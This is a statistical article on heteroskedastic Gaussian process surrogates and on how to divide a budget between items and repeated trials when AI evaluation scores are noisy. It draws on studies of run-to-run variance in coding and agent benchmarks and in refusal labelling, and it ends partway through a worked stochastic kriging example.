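# Heteroskedastic Gaussian process surrogates and replicated batch design for noisy AI evaluations

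## Stochastic simulators, evaluation suites and repeated runs

A stochastic simulator is a computer program that imitates a process with random elements, such as an epidemic or warehouse operations, and can return a different output each time it runs on the same inputs. When each run takes a lot of computation, statisticians fit a surrogate, also called an emulator, to a limited number of runs. A surrogate is a statistical model that quickly predicts the simulator's output at untried inputs. It is usually a Gaussian process, and statisticians have well-developed methods for choosing which inputs to run, and how many times to run each, while fitting one.

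People who test AI systems face a similar problem. A model that passes a task in an evaluation suite once may fail it the next time. More attempts give a steadier score but cost more. The two literatures overlap little, and there seems to be no published study that applies the full simulator method, with its surrogate for the noise and its planned repeats, to an AI evaluation suite, so what carries over has to be worked out from the methods themselves.

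### An epidemic and a coding task

A standard epidemic model sorts a fixed population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. *Replication or exploration?* (Binois, Huang and colleagues, 2017) uses it as a test case with two inputs, the number of people infected at the start and the number susceptible; everyone else starts out immune. Infections and recoveries happen at random times, at rates that depend on the current counts, until nobody is infected. The output is the total number of infected-days. A *run* is one execution of the program, and a *replicate* is a further run at the same inputs.

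If the analyst changes only the random seed, the number that starts the program's random number generator, the output changes by an amount that depends on the inputs. If nobody is infected at the start, the output is always zero. In the most variable region, the output's standard deviation reaches about 90, because the outbreak either dies out quickly or infects a large part of the population.

All this fits in one line:

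$$y = f(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, r(x)).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output of one run, and $f(x)$ is the average output over infinitely many runs at $x$. The noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $r(x)$. A simulator is *heteroskedastic* when $r(x)$ changes from input to input, as it does in the epidemic. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (Baker, Barbillon and colleagues, 2020) uses the same equation for stochastic simulators in general. One of its examples is a model of the 2014 Ebola epidemic that follows about 4.5 million synthetic Liberians through their daily contacts. The model's transmissibility parameter sets only the chance of infection at each contact, so the same value can produce different epidemics.

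In an evaluation, an *item* is one prompt or task together with its grading rule, and a *trial* is one attempt by a model at an item. A *setting* is a condition of the trial, such as the sampling temperature (how random the choice of each word is), the token budget or the agent software around the model. A further trial of the same item under the same setting is again a replicate. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide for developers, uses nearly the same vocabulary and points out that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another.

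In a typical coding task, the agent tries to fix a reported bug in a real software project, and the trial counts as a pass if automated tests succeed afterwards. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 500 such tasks ten times for each of twelve combinations of model, agent software and temperature. Within each combination, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs. The variation persisted even at temperature 0, which in theory removes the randomness from sampling. Floating-point arithmetic and the way servers batch requests are enough to make two attempts diverge.

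So an evaluation has no single seed that the tester could fix. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) write the score as a function of task, agent, environment and scorer. They trace variation between trials to all four and to the software that runs the test, with causes such as ambiguous wording, random decoding, rate limits, timeouts and fuzzy answer matching. In the simulator equation, $\varepsilon$ covers all of this variation, $x$ is an item together with a setting, $f(x)$ is the average score over infinitely many trials, and $r(x)$ is the variance of a single trial's score. For a pass/fail item, $f(x)$ is the success probability $p$ and $r(x)$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for Anthropic's 50% task and 0.09 for the 90% one.

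Graded scores come closer to the simulator case. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the delivered program on a million flights that no agent saw. They repeated the task 52 times for each of six pairings of agent and model. For the median pairing, the standard deviation between runs that obeyed the task's data rules was 0.0107 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the highest and lowest pairing averages. Almost all of this noise arose while the agent was working, and very little came from the scoring. When the researchers retrained delivered programs from scratch, the scores came back to within about 0.0002 in the cases they checked.

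Evaluation noise is heteroskedastic as well. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and had another model label each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B the label changed between seeds on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at temperature 1.0. Some of those changes are the judge's inconsistency rather than the model's, but the judge is part of the measurement and its noise belongs in $r(x)$ too. The prompts also differ among themselves. Most got the same label every time, while one request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. (Those twenty trials span all four temperatures, so they are not strict replicates.)

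### A Gaussian process from the start

Suppose a simulator has one input and an analyst has run it at a handful of values. What should she predict in between?

Before any run takes place, a Gaussian process model treats $f$ as a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Each value therefore follows a bell curve, and the covariances between pairs of values fully describe how the values depend on one another. Learning one value shifts and narrows the bell curves of the others by a known formula.

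All the modelling therefore goes into the covariances, and the function that supplies them is the *kernel*, $k(x, x')$. A common one, given by Amini and Van Nieuwenhuyse (2025), in *A Tutorial on Kriging-Based Stochastic Simulation Optimization*, is the squared exponential:

$$k(x,x') = \nu \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two inputs, $\nu$ is the variance of $f$ before any data, and $\ell$ is the *length scale*. At a distance of half a length scale the correlation is 0.88. At one length scale it is 0.61, and at two only 0.14. With a short length scale, $f$ can turn sharply and a run is informative only about its close neighbours. With a long one, $f$ varies gently and a single run bears on a wide stretch of inputs. (Other kernels, the Matérn family in particular, allow rougher functions.)

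Noise enters in a simple way. In the plain version every run has the same noise variance, $\tau^2$, and the noise of one run is independent of the noise of any other. It therefore adds nothing to the covariance between two runs, and adds $\tau^2$ to the variance of each run. If $K_N$ is the table of kernel values for all pairs among $N$ runs, the covariance matrix of the outputs is $K_N + \tau^2 I_N$: the same table with $\tau^2$ added down the diagonal. Write $\mathbf{y}$ for the outputs after subtracting their overall mean, and $\mathbf{k}_N(x)$ for the kernel values between a new input $x$ and the $N$ inputs already run. The standard rule for conditioning a joint normal distribution then gives the prediction for $f(x)$, again relative to the overall mean, and its variance:

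$$\mu_N(x) = \mathbf{k}_N(x)^\top (K_N + \tau^2 I_N)^{-1}\,\mathbf{y},$$

$$\sigma_N^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_N(x)^\top (K_N + \tau^2 I_N)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}_N(x).$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed outputs, with weights that depend on how close each run's input is to $x$ and to the inputs of the other runs. The variance equals the prior variance at $x$ minus the reduction in uncertainty about $f(x)$ from the observed runs. The variance for the output of a new run at $x$ also includes the noise variance $\tau^2$.

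An example with a single run shows what the diagonal term does. Let $\nu = 1$, let the overall mean be 0, and let the run return 2. Without noise, the prediction at that input is 2 with variance 0, and one length scale away it is 1.21 with variance 0.63. With $\tau^2 = 1$, the prediction at the input that was run drops to 1 with variance 0.5, and one length scale away it is 0.61 with variance 0.82. Both predictions are halved because the noise variance equals the signal variance.

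The variance formula does not depend on the outputs $\mathbf{y}$, so an analyst who knows the kernel and the noise variance can calculate, before running anything, how much uncertainty a planned set of runs would leave. Design methods for simulators rely on this. In practice, she has to estimate $\nu$, $\ell$ and $\tau^2$ from the same runs, usually by maximum likelihood, and Baker and colleagues warn that plugging in these estimates omits their uncertainty from the predictive variance. A constant $\tau^2$ is also plainly wrong for the epidemic. Binois, Gramacy and Ludkovski (2016), in *Practical heteroskedastic Gaussian process modeling for large simulation experiments*, give each input its own variance on the diagonal and learn those variances with a second Gaussian process.

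### What a repeat reveals

Suppose two runs at neighbouring inputs return 10 and 40. $f$ may climb steeply between them, or it may be flat and the noise large. A Gaussian process with a short length scale and almost no noise passes through both points, and one with a long length scale and a lot of noise runs between them. Choosing between these fits requires an assumption about smoothness, and even that may not be enough. If we assume $f$ cannot change that much over so short a distance, the gap must be noise. With many runs and a constant noise variance, the assumption can work well enough, since every pair of neighbours contributes to the estimate of one number. It is much less reliable when each input has its own noise variance $r(x)$, because a single output must then be used to estimate both $f(x)$ and $r(x)$.

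A replicate removes the ambiguity. Two runs at the same $x$ share the same $f(x)$, so their difference is $\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$, which has variance $2r(x)$ and contains no signal at all. With $a$ replicates and their average $\bar y$, the sample variance

$$\hat r(x) = \frac{1}{a-1}\sum_{j=1}^{a}\left(y_j - \bar y\right)^2$$

equals $r(x)$ on average, whatever shape $f$ has and whatever kernel the analyst chose. The average $\bar y$ meanwhile estimates $f(x)$ with variance $r(x)/a$. This is why *Replication or exploration?* describes replication as "a pure look at noise".

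A single pass through an evaluation suite gives an average score but does not show how much the result on each task varies between runs. If a model solves 172 of 500 tasks (34.4%) with one trial each, it may have a 34.4% chance on every task, or it may always solve the same 172 tasks and never the other 328. Five trials per task would distinguish these cases. In the first, the model would solve about 88% of tasks at least once and only 0.5% all five times, while in the second both figures would be 34.4%. Bjarnason and colleagues estimated from ten runs that a coding model with the same average solves 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% on all five. These figures fall between the two cases, so the tasks differ in difficulty and many of them are also noisy.

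### Which inputs, how often, how many at once

Each replicate uses a run that could have tested a new input. With a budget of $N$ runs of equal cost, the analyst chooses $n$ distinct inputs and the number of runs $a_i$ for each, so that $\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = N$. Running every input only once covers more of the input space, but she can then estimate the noise only through the surrogate's assumptions. Repeating a few inputs many times gives her good estimates at those inputs but little information about the rest.

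Binois and Gramacy (2021), describing their *hetGP* software package, fit the epidemic model using 200 inputs spread over the whole space. They drew the number of replicates for each input at random between 1 and 100, for 9,654 runs in total. This design is fine for a demonstration with a fast simulator. If each run took an hour, the runs would take about a year, and many would be wasted because low-noise regions get as many runs as the region where an outbreak may or may not take off. Giving every input the same number of replicates has the same problem.

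AI evaluations nonetheless usually run every scenario the same number of times. One exception, *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026), chooses each trial based on the failures found so far. It tests this method by replaying 824 recorded trials of 70 airline customer-service scenarios. With 50 trials, the method found 86% of the failures, weighted by impact, that a perfectly informed tester could have found, compared with 25% for equal allocation. The advantage shrank as the number of trials approached the full 824. The method is designed to find damaging failures and uses no Gaussian process, so the result is good evidence that uneven allocation can help find such failures, but weak evidence about estimating an average score.

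Choosing one run at a time lets each result inform the next choice but leaves most of a computing cluster idle. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka completed 312 agent runs in two days by using four machines with four runs on each at a time; one after another, the same runs would have taken about a month. Analysts therefore often work in *batches*, groups of runs or trials that they choose together before seeing any results. The full allocation question is which inputs to run again, which new ones to try, and how many runs to commit to at once, given a fixed budget.

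The analogy between simulator inputs and evaluation items is imperfect. Fifty initial infections are closer to sixty than to two hundred, but items have no natural coordinates, so a kernel has no obvious distance to use. Many items return only a pass or a fail, so their noise is far from normal. A suite also has a finite number of items, while a simulator has a practically endless supply of untried inputs. Some items also take more compute than others. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, compared 289 software and cybersecurity tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026) and found that the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task tended to grow with the time the task takes a human.

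## Choosing what to estimate and measuring the noise in a pilot

An evaluator has to choose which quantity to estimate before dividing a budget between items and repeats. Four quantities are common, and a design that suits one can be wasteful for another.

The *fixed-suite mean* is the average true score on the items in the suite. A developer who only wants to know whether each new version of an agent got worse on the same 200 tasks needs this mean. The *population mean* is the average true score on a wider set of tasks that the items represent. Most readers of a coding leaderboard want this, since they care about fixing bugs in general rather than the 500 in the benchmark. Someone who plans to use an agent for the task in one particular item needs *that item's own rate*. Someone choosing between two models needs the *difference* between them, either on the fixed suite or in the population.

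Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the fixed-suite mean "benchmark accuracy" and the population mean "generalized accuracy" in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST. According to NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. This can happen because estimates of generalized accuracy include extra uncertainty about which questions ended up in the benchmark.

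### Two components of variance

Suppose a suite has $N$ items and each gets $R$ trials. ($N$ counted runs in the simulator formulas; from here on it counts items.) Item $i$ has true mean $p_i$, and a single trial of it has variance $v_i$, which is $r(x)$ in the simulator equation. The average of its $R$ trials, $\bar y_i$, misses the population mean $\mu$ for two reasons:

$$\bar y_i - \mu = (p_i - \mu) + (\bar y_i - p_i).$$

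The first bracket is the item's difficulty. Over random draws of items it has variance $\sigma_b^2$, the between-item variance. The second bracket is luck in the trials. It has variance $v_i/R$ for a given item, and so $\sigma_w^2/R$ on average over items, where $\sigma_w^2$ is the mean within-item variance. Luck averages zero on every item, easy or hard, so the two brackets are uncorrelated and their variances add. Averaging over $N$ independently drawn items then divides the sum by $N$:

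$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{R}\right).$$

More items shrink both terms, but more trials per item shrink only the second.

For the fixed-suite mean, every repeat of the evaluation uses the same items, so the difficulties $p_i$ are constants, $\sigma_b^2$ drops out, and the variance is $\sigma_w^2/(NR)$. Enough repetition can therefore make the estimate as precise as needed, and giving noisy items more of the trials can reduce the variance further. The estimate of a single item's pass rate has variance $v_i/R$, so it needs many trials to be precise. For an item with a 50% pass rate, five trials leave a standard error of 0.22, and a 95% margin of ±0.1 takes about 96 trials.

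With pass/fail items, the two components always add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$, but you can't tell the split from the average score. NIST gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A set of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, results on each table question varied less from trial to trial, but the table questions differed more from each other. Repeating trials would therefore help more on the logic task.

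### How much repetition can buy

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the split on 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They ran 16 models five times on each problem under each of two prompts, one detailed and one minimal, and scored all 15,840 attempts with the site's own judge. They set the temperature to 0.3 where the provider allowed it. With the detailed prompt, the average model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, so repeated runs gave different results on only about a fifth of them.

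Dividing the variance at one trial per item by the variance at infinitely many gives

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2} = 1 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2},$$

which Zhou and colleagues call the variance ceiling. Its median was 1.34 across 14 models (they left out two whose decoding settings or output limits were inconsistent). It ranged from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash, and the minimal prompt gave a similar median of 1.29. Because the width of a confidence interval goes with the square root of the variance, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. Put another way, running about 133 problems once each would estimate the median model's population mean as well as running the 99 problems forever.

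In the same data, the common shortcut of treating five runs on each of 99 problems as 495 independent coin flips gives intervals of the wrong width. For GPT-4.1, which scored 59.6%, this pooled interval is 8.6 percentage points wide. The correct interval for the population mean, which covers new problems, is 18.2 points wide, because repeated runs of one problem provide largely the same information. The correct interval for the fixed-suite mean, which covers only these 99 problems, is 4.1 points wide, because it excludes the stable differences in difficulty that the pooled calculation counts as random noise. Over the 14 models, the pooled interval was a median 2.05 times too narrow for the population mean and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed-suite mean. In simulations that matched three of the models, a nominal 95% pooled interval contained the population mean only 60 to 72% of the time.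 With correct intervals for the population mean, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to distinguish.

So why not always run each item once and spend the rest on new items? If new items are free, that is the best plan for the population mean. They usually aren't, since somebody has to write each task, check it and keep it out of training data. Let a new item cost $c_p$ and a trial cost $c_g$, so that a budget $B$ buys $N = B/(c_p + Rc_g)$ items. Substituting into the variance formula gives

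$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma_b^2 c_p + \sigma_w^2 c_g + \sigma_b^2 c_g R + \frac{\sigma_w^2 c_p}{R}\right).$$

Only the last two terms depend on $R$. One rises and the other falls, and setting the derivative to zero gives the best repeat count:

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}.$$

With a variance ratio of 0.28, from the median components, this comes to $0.53\sqrt{c_p/c_g}$. Zhou and colleagues conclude that repetition becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a trial, and that their own five runs would be optimal at a ratio of about 88. The 3.5 threshold is somewhat low because the number of trials must be a whole number. A direct comparison of $R=1$ with $R=2$ shows that the second trial is worthwhile only when a problem costs more than $2\sigma_b^2/\sigma_w^2$, or about seven, times as much as a trial.

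The interval's width changes little with $R$ near the optimum, so a rough estimate of the ratio is enough to choose $R$. Using five runs widens the interval by 1.3% if the true optimum is about 16, and by 9% if it is about 1.6. The formula assumes that all items cost the same and all trials cost the same, and Zhou and colleagues call $R^*$ illustrative for that reason. They also took the most recent problems instead of sampling from a defined population, so "new problems" is an idealisation even in their own data.

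### Comparing two models

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks, Wang found that noise from repeated answers is usually larger than noise from the choice of questions, so averaging over repeats can add a lot of statistical power.

The main difference is that Wang compared models in pairs on the same questions. With $R$ trials per item for each of models A and B, the variance of the difference in scores is

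$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y_A - \bar y_B) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_d^2 + \frac{\sigma_{w,A}^2 + \sigma_{w,B}^2}{R}\right),$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance across items of the difference $p_{A,i} - p_{B,i}$. If the two models find the same items hard, most of the variation in difficulty cancels and $\sigma_d^2$ is small. The luck in the trials doesn't cancel, because each model draws its own.

Suppose both models have the same $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$, and their item rates have correlation $c$. The item part is then $2\sigma_b^2(1-c)$ and the trial part, at one trial each, is $2\sigma_w^2$. The trial part is larger whenever $c > 1 - \sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2$. With the ratio $\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2 = 0.28$ from Zhou and colleagues, this holds for any correlation above 0.72. Repeated trials can therefore help in comparing two similar models even on a benchmark where they barely reduce the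 noise in a single score.

The gains can be large. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, is a typical case. Two models near 50% that each answer every question once must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Two training runs that start from the same checkpoint are even more alike. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug fixes that Bjarnason and colleagues also used, Wang found that the standard error from the questions was about a sixth of that from the answers. The ceiling for that comparison is therefore about $1 + 6^2 = 37$, compared with 1.34 for a single LeetCode score.

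Temperature also affects where the noise comes from. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, more of the noise came from the questions at temperature 0.2 and from the answers at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Zhou and colleagues worked at 0.3 and warn that their ceilings are specific to that temperature.

The single-score ceiling also depends on the benchmark. Wang found that the pass rates of individual questions roughly follow a Beta($p$, $1-p$) distribution, where $p$ is the model's average score. Under that distribution, $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are equal, so the ceiling is 2. On the LeetCode problems, all 16 models had more pass rates close to 0 or 1 than this distribution would give.

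Results from other recent evaluations are mixed. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort on 50 computer-use tasks with five seeds. The model got full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in no runs on the other six. The table compares these results with figures from the coding studies.

| Evaluation and model | $\sigma_w^2$ | $\sigma_b^2$ | Ceiling |
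|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen-Turbo | 0.011 | 0.218 | 1.05 |
| *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra | 0.008 | 0.106 | 1.08 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 at temperature 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 1.4 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.064 | 0.090 | 1.71 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE at temperature 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2.0 |

The LeetCode rows are published estimates, and the others are calculated from published results. The two from Bjarnason and colleagues are rough because they use the spread of only ten suite scores and assume independent trials. Even so, no single ceiling applies to all AI evaluations. The ceiling can also change with the software around the model. When GPT-6 Astra did the same 50 tasks through a faster input-output mode, five tasks gave mixed results instead of two, which multiplies $\sigma_w^2$ by 2.5.

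The choice of target also changes how to read published advice on sample size. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, when the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the suite per agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Their calculation includes only $\sigma_w^2$, which is correct for comparing agents on those 500 tasks. For a claim about other tasks, the variance also includes $\sigma_d^2/N$, which more runs do not reduce.

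Wang also warns that the average itself can be the wrong quantity to estimate. If model A answers each question correctly 60% of the time and model B 90% of the time, B has a much higher average score. But a user who takes the majority answer over many attempts would score 100% with either model. An evaluator should therefore estimate the average only if it reflects what users will experience.

### When the target is a verdict

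Safety testers often want a verdict on each prompt, such as whether the model refuses it, and treat the majority label over many trials as the truth. Larsen checked how often a single trial gives the same verdict. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response agreed with the majority of all 20 responses, which covered four temperatures, 92.5% of the time. At a fixed temperature, with the majority of five seeds as the reference, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Using three seeds at temperature 1.0 raised agreement to 94.8%.

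These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because the majority verdict used as the reference includes the trial being tested. For example, if a model refuses a prompt 51% of the time and complies otherwise, one trial matches the long-run verdict about half the time, but it matches the majority of a set of five that contains it about 69% of the time. True agreement at temperature 1.0 is therefore probably below 90.3%.

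Labels were least stable on borderline prompts. Within each of the four models, prompts with a higher compliance rate had less stable labels, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. This is partly because the models refuse most prompts, so a higher compliance rate usually means a more even split, and the variance $p(1-p)$ is highest at an even split. The subject matter is more informative. On 112 copyright-related requests, the most common label covered only 57% of responses on average, compared with 99% on 15 prompts about self-harm. Larsen assigned these categories afterwards by keyword. A majority label also hides rare failures, since a prompt the model complies with once in twenty trials still counts as a refusal.

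### What a replicate captures

Replicates measure only the variation caused by things that change between an evaluator's trials. If something stays the same across all of them, the replicates can't show its effect, even if it would be different in another laboratory or next month.

*Token sampling* is the easiest source to capture, because every trial above temperature 0 makes fresh random draws. In agent tasks, a small early difference can decide the outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two DeepSWE attempts at the same task at temperature 1.0 typically diverge at the fifth token. Such differences have more chances to grow in longer tasks. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, one Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. Scores varied most on tasks that span several applications.

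*Serving hardware* adds noise even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. Computers round after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$ in the last digit. Servers process requests from many users in batches to save time, and the order of the additions depends on the batch size, as *LLM-42* (2026) explains. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on how many other requests are in its batch. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, the model can pick a different one, and everything after it can change too. A fixed seed doesn't remove this noise because it controls only the sampling, and repeatable arithmetic needs software whose results don't depend on the batch (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the problem persists at higher temperatures, since rounding shifts the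 probabilities from which the model samples.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect by running models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. In the common 16-bit format BF16, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME'24, a small set of competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve combinations. On the much larger MATH500, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviations fell to 0 and 0.12 points.

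Replicates on a busy shared server capture the part of this variation that comes from changing batches, but they miss the rest if every trial runs on the same cards with the same batch size. An evaluator who makes her setup fully repeatable will get identical results each time and may conclude that the noise is gone. Her score is still one draw from the twelve scores that Yuan and colleagues would have found, but her replicates no longer show the spread.

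*The judge* adds noise when a model does the grading. Larsen isolated this noise by looking at prompts whose five responses at temperature 0 were byte-for-byte identical. The judge still gave mixed labels on 9 of 154 such prompts for Qwen 2.5 7B, but on only 1 of 643 for Llama. An evaluator can measure judge noise by grading stored transcripts again, which is usually much cheaper than running the agent again. Some evaluations have little judge noise. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times and traced 60.5% of the variance in its overall score to whether the agent reached a formally verified final state. Of 32 test points, 16 flipped between passing and failing.

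Replicates capture a judge's inconsistency but not its leniency. Larsen's two judge models agreed on only 89.1% of the responses they both scored. A second judge or a human check on a sample would expose such a difference. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends validating automated scores against human ones.

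*The environment* includes the machine an agent works on, with its time limits, memory and installed packages. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Anthropic found that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous resource settings. Replicates run only at the tightest setting will include some random timeouts but won't reveal that gap. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers recalibrated time, processor and memory limits so that they no longer affect scores. Buchanan, Linderman and Re write in *Benchmarks as Software* that environments also decay as the outside software they depend on changes. They found defects of various kinds in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points. Running more trials on the broken tasks would not have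 measured that error.

*Drift of the served model* is the hardest source to see. A provider can update a model, or change how it is served, without changing the model's name. Replicates that all run in one afternoon can't detect this. In the LeetCode study, each model's five runs went into a single batch job, and different models ran on different days over two weeks, so any drift would have affected the comparison between models without being noticed.

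### When trials stop being independent

The variance formula divides by $R$ because it assumes that the errors in an item's trials are independent. Several of the sources above can violate that assumption. For example, if a provider caches a response and returns it for every trial, five trials give no more information than one, $\sigma_w^2$ appears to be zero, and the items look perfectly polarised. More generally, if the errors in an item's trials have correlation $\rho$, $R$ trials are equivalent to only $R/(1+(R-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With $\rho = 0.2$, ten trials are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones.

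A shared shift does more damage, because it affects all the items at once. Suppose each session (a day, say, or a batch job) adds its own random amount with variance $\sigma_s^2$ to every score. With trials spread evenly over $D$ sessions, the variance of the fixed-suite mean becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{NR} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{D}.$$

Adding items or trials does not reduce the second term. With 500 items, ten trials each and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.11$, as in the DeepSWE row of the table, independent trials would give a standard error of 0.47 points. If sessions shift the score by a standard deviation of one point and all the trials run in one session, the true standard error is 1.1 points. Spreading the trials over five sessions reduces it to 0.65. Running both models in the same sessions further helps a comparison, because whatever part of the shift they share cancels in the difference.

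A pilot can test for this if each pass through the suite runs in a different session. The variance of whole-pass scores estimates the trial noise in a suite score, and so does the mean within-item variance divided by $N$. Wang notes that the two estimates agree only if the randomness acts separately on each question, so a pass-to-pass variance well above the item-level estimate suggests a shared shift. In a small pilot, passing this test rules out only large shifts. With five passes, the ratio of the first estimate to the second exceeds 2.4 about one time in twenty even without a shared shift, and the one-point shift in the example would raise the ratio only to about 1.45 on average.

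Zhou and colleagues also compared pass rates across the five run labels and tested whether runs with neighbouring labels agreed more often than others. They found nothing with either check. But the labels did not record the order in which the provider processed the requests, so the checks could not have caught drift during the job or reuse of a stored response. They recommend timestamping requests or deliberately interleaving them. Comparing the response texts is also worthwhile, since long identical answers at a high temperature would be a strong sign of caching.

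### What two or three trials can show

Given a pilot with $R$ trials per item, the estimate of $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of the items' sample variances. The variance of the item averages overstates $\sigma_b^2$, because luck spreads those averages out too, so

$$\hat\sigma_b^2 = s^2(\bar y_i) - \frac{\hat\sigma_w^2}{R}.$$

The correction matters most in paired comparisons, where the item variance is small. In Wang's test with five answers per question on MATH500, omitting it produced errors of 70% in the paired item variance, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Item-level results also give a more precise estimate of $\sigma_w^2$ than the spread of whole-suite scores. In an example with 100 questions and five answers each, Wang found that the estimate from suite scores had about 500 times the variance.

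Two trials per item are enough to separate the components. Zhou and colleagues estimated the ceiling from two or three runs on half their problems and compared it with the value on the other half. The average error was 0.18 to 0.27, and using all five runs still left an error of 0.16, because the two halves contained different problems. The ceiling typically exceeds 1 by only 0.34, so these errors are too big for reporting it as a finding, but they are tolerable for choosing a repeat count because the cost curve is so flat. Results from another benchmark can't replace a pilot. When *AgentSWE* (2026) evaluated the same starting agent four or five times on each of five benchmarks, the standard deviation of the agent's score ranged from 4.5 on one to 20.8 on another.

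A small pilot estimates the average noise far better than the noise of any single item. With two pass/fail trials, an item's sample variance is 0 if the results agree and 0.5 if they differ. For an item with a 90% pass rate, the results will agree 82% of the time, giving an estimated variance of zero. An evaluator who ran further trials only on the items whose results differed would miss most items with this pass rate. To get usable variances for individual items from so few trials, she has to also use data from similar items, as a simulator analyst does when she fits a smooth surface to the noise.

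## Fitting a surrogate for the mean and the noise

An analyst who runs a simulator several times at each input can estimate the noise there from the sample variance. The simplest surrogate for uneven noise, *stochastic kriging*, plugs these estimates directly into the Gaussian process ("kriging" is the geostatisticians' word for Gaussian process prediction). Ankenman, Nelson and Staum (2010) introduced it in *Stochastic Kriging for Simulation Metamodeling* to separate the simulator's own randomness from the analyst's uncertainty about the response surface between the inputs she has run.

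Let $N$ count runs again, with $a_i$ of them at each of $n$ distinct inputs $x_i$. Stochastic kriging predicts

$$\mu_n(x) = \mathbf{k}_n(x)^\top (K_n + D_n)^{-1}\,\bar{\mathbf{y}},$$

$$\sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_n(x)^\top (K_n + D_n)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}_n(x).$$

These are the constant-noise formulas with two changes. The vector $\bar{\mathbf{y}}$ holds the $n$ averages over replicates instead of the $N$ outputs, and the diagonal matrix $D_n$ holds $\hat r(x_i)/a_i$, the estimated noise variance of each average, instead of one shared $\tau^2$.

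### Five runs at two inputs

A small example shows what the diagonal does. Suppose $f$ has prior mean 0 and prior variance 1, and its values at two inputs have correlation 0.8. Input 1 has noise variance 4, and its four runs average 1.0. Input 2 has noise variance 0.25, and its only run returned 0.2. For now, the analyst knows both noise variances.

The average at input 1 has noise variance $4/4 = 1$, and the single run at input 2 has 0.25. The matrix to invert is therefore

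$$K_n + D_n = \begin{pmatrix} 1 + 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 + 0.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

with determinant 1.86. Working through the formulas gives a predicted mean of 0.41 at input 1, with variance 0.33, and a mean of 0.25 at input 2, with variance 0.18.

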